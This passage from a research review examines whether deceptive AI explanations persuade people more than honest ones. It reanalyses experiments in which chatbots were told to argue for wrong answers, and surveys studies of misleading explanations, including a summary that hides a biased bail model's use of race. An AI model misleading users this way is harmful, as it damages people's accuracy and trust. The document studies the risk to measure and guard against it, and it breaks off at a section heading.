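People also varied much more in how they responded to deceptive advice than to truthful advice. Acceptance rates for Claude's wrong answers averaged 45.7% but ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, compared with 16 for its right answers. Each person faced only about five questions of each kind, so chance alone would produce standard deviations of roughly 24 and 15 points. Chance could therefore explain nearly all the variation in accepting truthful advice, but some people really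 were easier to mislead than others.

### What people knew and how sure they were

The researchers told quiz takers that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI". When asked at the end, 91% of those who had chatted with Claude correctly said it was an AI, despite the typos. They had still followed its advice more often than people followed human advice, so recognizing an AI did little to protect them.

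Among people with a human partner, 51% wrongly thought they had been talking to an AI. They did not differ significantly from the rest in acceptance or accuracy. This is a weak test of whether the belief itself matters, because the beliefs were not randomly assigned and the groups were small. The result agrees with the 2022 headline experiment, in which calling the adviser a human or an AI made no significant difference.

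Talking to a persuader made people more confident. Average confidence was 66.5% among people who worked alone, 75.3% with a human persuader and 78.9% with Claude. Accuracy averaged over truthful and deceptive questions did not rise. If a confidence rating is read as the chance of being right, people working alone were underconfident by about 4 points, and people who had talked to Claude were overconfident by about 10. Liu and colleagues warn that AI arguments may make people surer of wrong answers. This is plausible, but these averages cannot show it directly because they combine right and wrong answers. More confident people were still correct more often, whether their persuader was a human or an AI.

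### A second model

The first version of the paper listed its reliance on a single model as a limitation. The follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, and had no human persuaders. In it, 374 quiz takers chatted with the model and 185 worked alone. The researchers replaced the forecasts with six statements about personal finance and twelve about conspiracies, half of them true. One of the true statements was that tobacco companies spent decades hiding evidence that smoking kills.

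On the trivia and illusion questions that both experiments used, people accepted DeepSeek's answer 91.9% of the time when it was right and 34.7% when it was wrong. The figures for Claude were 94.0% and 40.0%. Claude was significantly more persuasive overall, but the difference was not significant for truthful or deceptive advice separately. People in the first experiment scored roughly 80% on these questions without advice. Compared with that baseline, DeepSeek's truthful advice raised accuracy by about 12 points and its deceptive advice lowered it by about 15, though these estimates are approximate because the baseline comes from a different group of people. The pattern is much like Claude's, and accuracy again had more room to fall than to rise.

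### What a quiz leaves out

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a quiz makes persuasion easy in some ways. The questions have definite answers, few people have strong feelings about facts such as the capital of Vanuatu, and changing an answer isn't embarrassing. Quiz takers also had no particular reason to distrust their partner beyond the general warning. But a quiz also makes deception harder, because people already know many of the answers. The researchers list this knowledge and the persuaders' expertise among the factors that may have influenced their results.

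Jones and colleagues compare truth and falsehood more directly, because in the last conversation their persuaders argued against the participant's answer. In their experiment with GPT-5 and human persuaders, that conversation was about a question the participant had answered with high confidence, about 90% on average. Half of these answers were wrong, so truthful and deceptive arguments had similar room to change participants' minds.

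GPT-5 changed people's answers 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood (p = 0.06). For human persuaders the figures were 65% and 33%, a clearly significant gap. These figures come from only 140 final conversations with GPT-5 and 123 with humans, and the questions were mostly reasoning puzzles. Participants had also seen how often their adviser was right on four earlier questions. The borderline result for GPT-5 does not establish that truthful AI arguments persuade better than deceptive ones, but the difference was in that direction.

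## Whether starting beliefs make deception look stronger

People in both the quiz and the headline experiment already leaned towards the truth, so deceptive explanations had more room to change their beliefs than honest ones did. Either experiment could therefore show a deceptive advantage even if both kinds of explanation were equally convincing.

### Equal arguments with unequal effects

Suppose someone is 70% confident in a true statement, or odds of 7 to 3. An honest argument multiplies those odds by 7/3, to 49 to 9, which raises confidence to about 84.5%. A deceptive argument of the same strength divides the odds by 7/3, which makes them even and lowers confidence to 50%. The honest argument adds 14.5 percentage points and the deceptive one takes away 20, so the deceptive argument looks 5.5 points more persuasive.

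The symmetry is easier to see in log-odds, L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), because multiplying the odds by a number adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. A starting belief of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. The honest argument adds 0.85, giving about 1.7, and the deceptive one subtracts 0.85, giving 0. An argument's push is the change it makes in log-odds, counted as positive when belief moves in the direction the AI argues for.

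The reason for using this scale comes from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the statement were true than if it were false. Someone who treats an argument as evidence of a fixed strength will therefore feel the same push from any starting point. The change in percentage points depends on where they start:

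| Confidence in the truth before | Gain from honest argument | Loss from deceptive argument | Apparent deceptive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 17.8 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 14.5 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 10.6 | 5.1 |

When people start with less than 50% belief in the truth, perhaps because they share a common misconception, the bias makes honest explanations look stronger. If they start at 30%, the same honest argument raises their belief by 20 points, while the same deceptive one lowers it by 14.5.

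When people start near the truth, the response scale further inflates the advantage of deceptive explanations, because someone who already answered "definitely true" cannot record more agreement after an honest one.

### Other biases in the comparison

First ratings vary partly by chance, so someone who marks 95% today might have marked 85% yesterday. People selected for extreme first ratings therefore tend to give milder second ratings even without advice, an effect called **regression to the mean**. If an analysis includes only people who began close to the truth, this drift looks like movement towards falsehood. A drift of 3 points would add 3 points to the measured shift from deceptive explanations and subtract 3 from the shift from honest ones, increasing deception's apparent advantage by 6. Selecting people who began far from the truth has the opposite effect.

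The main comparisons in the two experiments avoid this problem. Danry and colleagues kept everyone's ratings, and the quiz had no first answers to select people by. The problem could affect the last conversation that Jones and colleagues ran, where truthful arguments went to people who were confidently wrong and deceptive ones to people who were confidently right. If people would change confident wrong answers on a second look more often than confident right ones, the truthful adviser would get credit for some corrections it did not cause, making deception look less persuasive by comparison.

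The statements researchers choose affect how far honest and deceptive advice can shift beliefs. People already doubt absurd false headlines, so deceptive advice has more room to change their beliefs than honest advice does. The reverse is true of popular misconceptions, which people already believe. Both experiments included arguments for and against each statement, so honest and deceptive advice started from the same average belief, but one could still have had more room to change it.

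**A tendency to answer "true" or "false".** Some people lean towards one answer whatever the statement. Viewers in *Why Don't People Lie More*, for example, believed 56% of true videos and 52% of false ones, so they leaned slightly towards belief in both cases. A constant lean does not affect belief shift, because it is present in both ratings. A lean that grows between the ratings does. Suppose participants become more suspicious during the task and drift by δ towards "false". On true statements, the drift adds δ to the deceptive shift and takes δ from the honest one, which raises the deceptive advantage by 2δ. On false statements it lowers the advantage by 2δ. If a share t of the statements is true, the overall bias is

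2δ(2t − 1),

which disappears when half the statements are true. About 61% of the headline ratings concerned true headlines, so a drift towards "false" would have inflated the overall advantage a little. But it would have pulled true and false headlines in opposite directions, and deceptive explanations had the larger effect on both. A general drift of this kind cannot explain that result.

### The quiz on three scales

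Quiz takers scored 70.2% without advice, 82.4% after truthful advice from Claude, and 55.1% after deceptive advice, so deception moved scores about 3 percentage points more than truth did. In log-odds, the three scores are 0.86, 1.54 and 0.20. On that scale, truthful advice had a very slightly larger effect than deceptive advice (0.69 versus 0.65).

Another way to adjust for the starting point is to divide each change by the largest change possible. Truthful persuasion could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, and Claude raised it by 12.2, or 41% of the maximum. Deceptive persuasion could lower accuracy by at most 70.2 points, and Claude lowered it by 15.1, or 22% of the maximum. On this scale, truthful persuasion looks almost twice as effective as deceptive persuasion.

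Each scale rests on a different assumption about how equally persuasive arguments would change people's answers. For the share of room, the assumption is that they would convert the same fraction of the people who would otherwise disagree, whether they argue for the right answer or the wrong one. This seems unlikely on a quiz. People who would have been right often knew the answer, while many who would have been wrong were guessing, and guessers are easier to convert. The share of room is therefore biased in favour of honest explanations.

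Some people who knew the answers were persuaded to change them, as the 30-point drop on the 12 easiest questions shows. Percentage points would be the fair scale if those people could not be moved and everyone else guessed. With two options, 29.8% wrong answers would then imply that about 60% of answers were guesses, half of them right. Truthful persuaders could correct the wrong guesses and deceptive persuaders could overturn the right ones, so both would have the same 29.8 points to gain. Deception's small lead would then reflect a real difference in persuasion, though one within the range of chance.

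Measuring belief change in log-odds falls between these two assumptions. It assumes that the same argument moves confident people by fewer percentage points but still moves them. That makes log-odds a reasonable default, but nobody has shown that it describes how people respond to AI arguments.

The table applies all three scales to the quiz's other results. The first number in each pair is for truthful persuasion and the second is for deceptive persuasion.

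| Persuader and questions | Accuracy alone | Change in points | Share of room | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all 54 | 70.2% | 12.2 / 15.1 | 41% / 22% | 0.69 / 0.65 |
| Claude, without forecasts | about 80% | 14 / 19 | 70% / 24% | 1.4 / 1.0 |
| Claude, without the 12 easiest | about 63% | 15.3 / 10.9 | 41% / 17% | 0.75 / 0.45 |
| Humans, all 54 | 70.2% | 7.8 / 7.8 | 26% / 11% | 0.41 / 0.35 |
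| DeepSeek v3, second experiment | 75.3% | 8.3 / 17.5 | 34% / 23% | 0.51 / 0.80 |

The two baselines marked "about" are estimates from the published averages. The 63% estimate assumes that people working alone got about 95% of the 12 easiest questions right.

The choice of scale can change whether deception or truth leads. In the second row, which excludes the forecasts, deception leads by 5 percentage points, but truth leads by 0.4 when the same answers are measured in log-odds. Without the 12 easiest questions, truth leads on every scale.

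The exception is DeepSeek, whose deceptive push was larger than its truthful one (0.80 against 0.51). Starting beliefs therefore do not explain all of its deceptive advantage. The new statements about finance and conspiracies seem to be responsible. If people working alone did as well on trivia and illusion questions as they had in the first experiment, they got about 66% of the new statements right. The same method gives about 67% with truthful DeepSeek and about 43% with deceptive DeepSeek. These figures are rough because they rely on the first experiment's baseline and come from a third of the questions.

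Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the deceptive effects, particularly DeepSeek's, may be larger partly because truthful persuasion had limited room to improve accuracy. Consistent with this limit, they found that Claude's lead over human persuaders in truthful persuasion was widest on the hardest third of the questions, where accuracy had the most room to rise.

### How precise the adjusted figures are

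The estimates of these pushes are all imprecise. Based on the published spread of scores, the difference between Claude's two pushes has a standard error of about 0.16. Claude's results are therefore compatible with equal pushes, but also with either push being larger by about 0.3, nearly half the size of the pushes themselves. DeepSeek's deceptive push is larger by 9 percentage points, which is almost three standard errors from zero. In log-odds it is larger by 0.29, which is only about one and a half standard errors from zero, so the difference is statistically significant in percentage points but not in log-odds.

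The pushes are also group measures, which can misrepresent how much individual people moved. Suppose half the people start at 50% and half at 90%, for an average of 70%, and every argument pushes each person by 0.85. Honest advice moves the two halves to 70% and 95.5%, for an average of 82.7%. Deceptive advice moves them to 30% and 79.4%, for an average of 54.7%. Calculating from the averages alone would give an honest push of 0.72 and a deceptive push of 0.66. Both are below the actual 0.85, and they differ even though the actual pushes were the same size.

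Those averages are very close to the 82.4% and 55.1% in the quiz. Equal pushes of 0.85 on questions of mixed difficulty would have produced almost the same results, as would many other combinations.

The same shrinkage appears in the researchers' own statistical model, which uses individual answers and allows for some people being better at the quiz than others. In that model, the gap in accuracy between truthful and deceptive advice from Claude is 1.53 in log-odds, compared with 1.34 when calculated from the group averages. For human persuaders, the figures are 0.91 and 0.76. The published results do not divide these gaps into a truthful part and a deceptive part. That would require adding the people who worked alone to the model and comparing them separately with those who received each kind of advice.

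### What the headline data allow

In the headline experiment, false headlines started at about 2.0 on the scale from 1 to 5 and true ones at about 3.25. Treating 1 as 0% and 5 as 100% turns these ratings into about 25% and 57%, which makes a similar analysis possible:

| | Change in rating, honest / deceptive | Share of room | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.39 / 0.68 | 38% / 22% | 0.59 / 0.76 |
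| True headlines | 0.54 / 0.94 | 29% / 40% | 0.55 / 0.93 |

Starting beliefs matter a lot for false headlines. In log-odds, the lead of deceptive explanations shrinks to 0.17, which could easily be chance. Measured as a share of the room beliefs had to move, honest explanations had the larger effect. These headlines therefore offer little evidence that deceptive explanations were more persuasive.

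Belief in the true headlines started only slightly above the midpoint, so honest explanations had almost as much room to raise it as deceptive ones had to lower it. Deceptive explanations still changed belief more on all three scales, and starting beliefs cannot explain much of that difference. This is the best evidence in the headline experiment that deceptive explanations really are more persuasive, but it comes from just 17 headlines.

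Some caution is needed because slider ratings are not probabilities. Someone who chooses "probably true" (4 on the scale) may not mean 75%. The starting beliefs are also approximate, but varying them within the range the published tables allow changes each push by only about 0.04, too little to affect the conclusion.

The explanations may also have differed in quality. In a count from the headline list in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, half of the honest explanations and half of the deceptive ones were logically valid, but the shares differed by type of headline. For true headlines, 10 of 17 deceptive explanations were valid, compared with 8 of 17 honest ones. For false headlines, 4 of 11 deceptive explanations were valid, compared with 6 of 11 honest ones. Honest explanations were therefore somewhat less often valid for true headlines, where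 the deceptive advantage holds up best. This probably had little effect, since validity made no significant difference to belief in true headlines.

The MIT Media Lab release includes individual ratings, which make a better analysis possible. Researchers could pair people who rated a headline 2 and then read that it was true with people who rated one 4 and then read that it was false. Both groups start equally far from the AI's position. Comparing honest and deceptive explanations within this matched sample would remove most of the baseline problem without requiring a choice of scale. Regression to the mean would remain because pairing selects people by their first rating, but the slider started at the previous answer, which should have kept random changes small.

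### Whether percentage points are what matters

One objection to this adjustment is that harm depends on the change in people's accuracy, not the change in log-odds. If deceptive advice lowers accuracy by 20 points and honest advice raises it by 14.5, then deception does more harm than honesty does good, and it hardly matters that the arguments were equally strong.

For questions about harm, this is right. Percentage points, or better still the number of people who end up making a bad decision, are the appropriate measure. They also show how much deception people can tolerate from an adviser that is usually honest. In the quiz, people with Claude as a partner would come out ahead as long as less than about 45% of its advice was deceptive:

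12.2 / (12.2 + 15.1) = 0.45.

For DeepSeek, the limit is about 32%. Both figures assume that people would still follow advice at the same rate if the mix of honest and deceptive advice changed.

The claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive is about the explanations, but the damage they do also depends on the audience. This matters when someone applies a result to a new subject. A reader who took the 5.5-point advantage in the worked example as a property of false arguments would expect it everywhere, but among people who start at 30%, the same two arguments would give honesty a 5.5-point advantage. A company that wants to know how much damage a misleading chatbot could do to well-informed customers should look at percentage points. One that uses human judges to choose between AI answers also needs to know whether false arguments have some persuasive strength that true ones lack,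 because its judges will often face questions on which they have no idea what to believe.

### Designs for a fair comparison

The simplest remedy is to use questions on which people start near 50%, as Schoenegger and colleagues recommend for future work. Points, log-odds and the share of room then give nearly the same answer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* came close to this by recruiting people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory. An earlier version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), explains that this also avoids comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways.

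If researchers test 200 statements on a small group and keep those with an average belief close to 50%, some will have scored there by chance and will move back towards their true level in the main experiment. Testing the statements on a larger group reduces this problem, and measuring starting beliefs again with new participants shows how much of it remains. An average of 50% can also mean that half the participants are sure the statement is true and half are sure it is false, rather than that everyone is undecided. Researchers should therefore report the spread of starting beliefs as well as the average.

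An experiment that uses only obscure questions can measure the strength of arguments more fairly, but its results may apply less to subjects that people know well. Schoenegger and colleagues mixed easier and harder questions partly because people usually know something about the subjects on which others try to persuade them. An experiment could achieve both fairness and realism by including questions with starting beliefs from 20% to 80% and estimating how much the explanations change beliefs at each level. If deceptive arguments really are stronger, they should still persuade more than honest ones in the middle of the range and on questions that most people initially get wrong.

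Each question should have an argument for each answer, and participants should be randomly assigned to see one of them. Including both a statement and its opposite, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", would cancel out any tendency to drift towards "true" or "false". The AI should also get the same instructions for both answers. Jones and colleagues used the same prompt for right and wrong answers, and told the model that correctness was not important. This keeps the effort behind the arguments equal, but arguments for right answers may then contain invented facts too.

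Researchers could measure random drift and regression to the mean with a group that gets no advice but answers twice, then subtract these effects from both shifts. The main experiment had no such group. In the quiz, some people worked alone, but they answered only once. The conspiracy researchers left out a control group because earlier studies of the same kind had found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Leaving it out is reasonable when participants are undecided, but less so when researchers select people for strong opinions.

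When the control group is used as the starting point, it also needs to be large. If as many quiz takers had worked alone as chatted with Claude, the standard error of the deceptive advantage would have fallen from about 3.3 points to 2.8.

Even when starting beliefs are balanced, a fair comparison needs groups who see only the AI's verdict on the same questions, so that the effect of its reasons can be separated from the effect of its verdict. The headline experiment included such groups, but the quiz did not, so the quiz cannot show how much of Claude's influence came from its arguments.

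## What an explanation adds to a bare verdict

In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations strengthened the effect of a verdict when people judged headlines, but hardly at all when they judged trivia. Before chatbots became common, researchers in explainable machine learning, a field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, were already comparing verdicts with and without explanations. They used much simpler systems than chatbots, but some of these researchers also tested explanations that were empty, misleading or plainly irrelevant, which helps to show what makes an explanation persuasive.

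### Explanations before chatbots

Most of the older systems were classifiers, programs that attach a label to an item, such as "positive" to a review or "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. They could not write reasons, so separate software produced an explanation in one of a few standard forms. Highlighting marked the words in a text that most influenced the label, and a heat map did the same for regions of an image. Feature weights listed the inputs, such as age or income, with a number for how much each affected the result. Rule summaries approximated the classifier with a short list of if-then statements.

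All of these are attempts to describe how the system reached its output. A chatbot's explanation is usually an argument that its answer is correct, and may have little to do with how the model reached that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, but nine of the 16 people they watched using ChatGPT took its reasons as a more or less faithful account of how it worked.

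Developers hoped that explanations would help people catch errors. If a heat map explaining a pneumonia diagnosis highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor should become suspicious. An honest explanation that reveals a bad reason should make people less likely to accept the verdict.

### Persuasion by content or by mere presence

An explanation might persuade because people weigh the reasons in it. It might also persuade just by being there, because a verdict that comes with reasons looks more careful than one without, whatever the reasons are. The two accounts differ on how much an explanation should add to the acceptance rate of a bare verdict:

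| Explanation | If content persuades | If mere presence persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Adds nothing | Adds as much as a real one |
| Visibly bad reasons | Lowers acceptance | Raises acceptance |
| Honest and deceptive | The more convincing reasons add more | Both add the same |

If explanations persuade people only by being present, whatever they say, deceptive ones cannot persuade more than honest ones, except where readers' starting beliefs leave them further to move toward a false verdict than a true one. If content matters, deceptive explanations can persuade more, but only where false arguments give readers better-looking reasons than true ones do. Either kind of argument could look better, since a deceiver can invent whatever facts suit the case, while an honest adviser's facts are more likely to fit together. An explanation's presence and its content could also both persuade readers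 at once.

### Explanations with no content

The idea of mere presence goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library copier to let someone else go first. For a five-page job, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises the group's proposal that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. A bigger favour is one such prompt, and people were less willing to accept an empty reason for it.

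Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Their 30 participants each planned a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw "placebic" ones, which had the form of a reason but were meant to carry no information. In one of these, the app asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

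Four people in each of the two groups given explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did. Typical trust ratings were also about a point higher on a five-point scale with either kind of explanation. The researchers ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. An exact test of the salad choices gives p = 0.09 for empty explanations against none, and about 0.03 when the two explanation groups are combined.

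The empty explanations did include a promise about the outcome, though. At the meal choice, participants read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", since the algorithm had calculated it. The four in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The real explanations included how certain the system was, and the four who chose the salad after reading them cited that certainty. Some of the apparent effect of simply having an explanation may therefore come from these extra claims.

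Later work on weak explanations has mostly gone against the idea that merely having an explanation makes an AI more persuasive. In an image-classification task, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Even sound explanations can reduce trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that plan their own actions, people trusted the agents less with full explanations than with none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex.

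*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) partly reconciles these findings. People who received empty explanations from an AI agent were about as satisfied as people who received useful ones, but they scored lower on the puzzles that followed. Researchers who measure only satisfaction can therefore mistake empty explanations for good ones, and many studies of explanations have measured little else. People who received empty explanations were also not significantly more satisfied than people who received none.

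### A misleading summary of a biased model

The clearest older evidence that content matters comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019). They built a deliberately objectionable model to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. First they asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. Race and gender were the least popular, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court were the most popular. The finished model used race and gender and ignored the two most popular facts. One of its rules classed a Black man who did not pay rent as risky.

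The researchers then generated three rule summaries of the model. All three matched its decisions in at least 97% of cases, so they predicted its decisions about equally well. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
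|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| Summary 2 | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Summary 3 | Absent | Shown | 88% |

A summary can leave out race and still reproduce a racially biased model's decisions if other facts about a person reveal their race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose two facts about each person, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model labels a person "risky" whenever x₂ is at least zero, but the summary gives the rule as x₁ being at least zero. The two rules agree for every possible person, so checking the model's outputs can't reveal that the summary gives the wrong reason. This resembles paltering because the summary is almost entirely right about the model's decisions but still leaves a false impression of how it makes them.

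Only about ten students saw each version, so the gap between 70% and 88% is not meaningful by itself. The gap between summaries with and without race and gender is far too big to be chance, and the students cited race and gender when explaining their answers. Simply seeing an explanation cannot account for this gap, because every student saw a set of rules of the same general form. But no group judged the model without seeing any rules, so the experiment cannot show how much an explanation adds. It also measured trust in a system rather than belief in a particular statement. Of six other students who could query the model and see different summaries of it, only one trusted it.

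### Explanations for right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that measured people's decisions instead of their trust, with 1,626 participants recruited online. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. They paid participants for each correct answer and told them after every answer whether it was right.

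The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases. A program chose the words by estimating how much each contributed to the verdict, while in some groups one of the researchers picked phrases by hand. For logic questions, the explanations were written arguments of up to two sentences. The preparation book explained only the right answers, so one of the researchers wrote an equally concise argument for every wrong option. When the AI picked a wrong option, participants read the argument for it, which is close to a deceptive AI explanation except that a human wrote it.

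Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and people who also saw highlights got 88%.

On beer reviews and logic questions, average accuracy stayed flat because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so for these changes to cancel out, the average loss per review when the AI was wrong must have been about five times the average gain when it was right. The gain was probably smaller because people usually accepted the AI's right answers even without an explanation, which left little room for improvement.

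This pattern fits the mere-presence account, since explanations increased acceptance whether or not the advice was right. It also fits the content account if the reasons for wrong answers looked as good as the reasons for right ones, as the researchers intended for the logic questions. The mere-presence account is harder to reconcile with the book review results, where the same kind of highlighting raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors on book reviews, so participants learned from the feedback to rely on it less. That would explain why participants relied less on the AI in general, but not why highlights in particular helped.

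In a sample of written comments, 42% of people who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to test the AI's reasoning. Almost twice as many said they used the highlights to read faster. Someone who uses an explanation as a summary is unlikely to notice from it that the AI is wrong. In a pilot study, people accepted wrong advice less often when the words supporting both possible verdicts were highlighted than when only one side was, probably because seeing both made them consider the alternative.

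### Why heat maps did not protect clinicians

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special training. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

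The clinicians assessed two cases without AI to set a baseline. In six others, they saw an AI model's estimates for the three diagnoses. Three of these cases used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the estimates alone or with heat maps of the X-ray regions behind the estimates.

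| AI model | Change in accuracy, estimate only | Change in accuracy, estimate and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The biased model's estimates alone caused most of the loss of accuracy, and adding heat maps reduced that loss by only 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). This interval means the heat maps could have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

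The explanation maps should have made the models' errors easy to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the team had thought these maps were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

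One reason they did not may be that a heat map is hard to interpret. It shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there or why that should matter. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. A written explanation such as "this patient probably has pneumonia because their bones are thin" would be much easier to reject.

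People may also supply their own reasons when none are given. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw which words a fake-review detector had relied on, but not why those words mattered. They either ignored the highlighted words or made up explanations, which were often wrong. When a language model described the broader patterns behind the words, participants compared its reasoning with their own and became more selective about following the detector. Similarly, a clinician who sees a patch that a model has highlighted on an X-ray could think of a medical reason for it that played no part in the model's output.

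The setting probably contributed too. Clinicians answered an online survey, so nobody's health depended on how carefully they checked. They also saw each kind of model only three times, which may have been too few for them to learn to distrust the biased one.

The results don't clearly support either account. If clinicians had understood and weighed the content of the maps, the irrelevant ones should have removed much of the biased model's influence. If the mere presence of maps made a model more persuasive, they should have increased the harm from the biased model. The estimated effect is in the opposite direction, and the upper limit of the interval is 2.7 points of extra harm. The simplest reading is that many clinicians took little notice of the maps and responded to the model's estimates.

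### A test with a language model

Kim and colleagues tested explanations written as ordinary paragraphs that anyone can read. In August 2024, 308 Americans each answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional AI. The researchers took the questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group of 50 had answered correctly. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

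For each question, the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer was correct and, in a separate chat, why the wrong answer was correct. The explanations for wrong answers were deceptive, but only mildly, because nobody told the model to be persuasive. To create the bare verdicts, the researchers removed the supporting text and kept the wording of the verdict the same. Half of the answers also came with three links to real and mostly accurate web pages, and each participant saw every combination once.

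| Theta's answer | Accepted without explanation | Accepted with explanation | Added by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no links | 67.2% | 78.2% | +11.0 |
| Wrong, no links | 78.2% | 82.8% | +4.6 |
| Right, with links | 73.4% | 79.9% | +6.5 |
| Wrong, with links | 68.2% | 76.9% | +8.7 |

Averaged over answers with and without links, explanations added about 9 points to the acceptance of right answers and 7 to the acceptance of wrong ones. That difference could easily be due to chance. Deceptive explanations did raise acceptance, since 7 points is nearly three standard errors from zero, but on these questions they added no more than honest ones.

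People accepted 78.2% of bare wrong answers and 67.2% of bare right ones, because the researchers had picked questions on which most people already leaned the wrong way. At least for right answers, the verdict seems to have mattered more than the reasons. Fewer than half of the pilot group had chosen the right answer unaided, so Theta's bare answer raised that share by roughly 17 points or more, compared with 11 for the explanation. The 17-point figure is approximate because a pilot of 50 people will have made some questions look harder than they are.

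Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. In responses without links, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Because these ratings were nearly equal, both accounts predict that the two kinds of explanation add about the same amount to a bare verdict.

Three of the 12 deceptive explanations contradicted themselves, which allows a better test. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but its population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and 69.7% of those with contradictory ones. They accepted 73.2% of wrong answers without explanations, averaged over responses with and without links. Consistent deceptive explanations therefore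 raised acceptance by about 10 percentage points, while contradictory ones didn't raise it and may have lowered it slightly.

This favours the content account, but the contradictions were not assigned at random. They appeared in three particular questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable anyway. Even so, seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, so many of them either missed the contradiction or did not care about it.

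The mere presence of an explanation also seems to have had some influence. In their comments, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one called its one-sentence answers incomplete. Because everyone saw answers both with and without explanations, those without may have looked worse by comparison, which would exaggerate what the explanations added. Danry and colleagues showed each person only one kind of answer, which may be part of why explanations added so little to their trivia verdicts.

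More forceful wording does not seem to make an explanation more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but this increase appeared to shrink as the explanations became more insistent. None of the explanations significantly affected accuracy.

Explanations also make people more confident, often without making them more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation without links raised average confidence by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and by nearly 0.6 when it was wrong. It also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from about two thirds to just over a quarter, whether Theta was right or wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well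 28 people could predict a model's answers. When they saw the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%. A deceptive explanation may therefore do some of its harm by stopping people from looking for a better answer, an effect that acceptance rates don't measure.

### Evidence that readers can check

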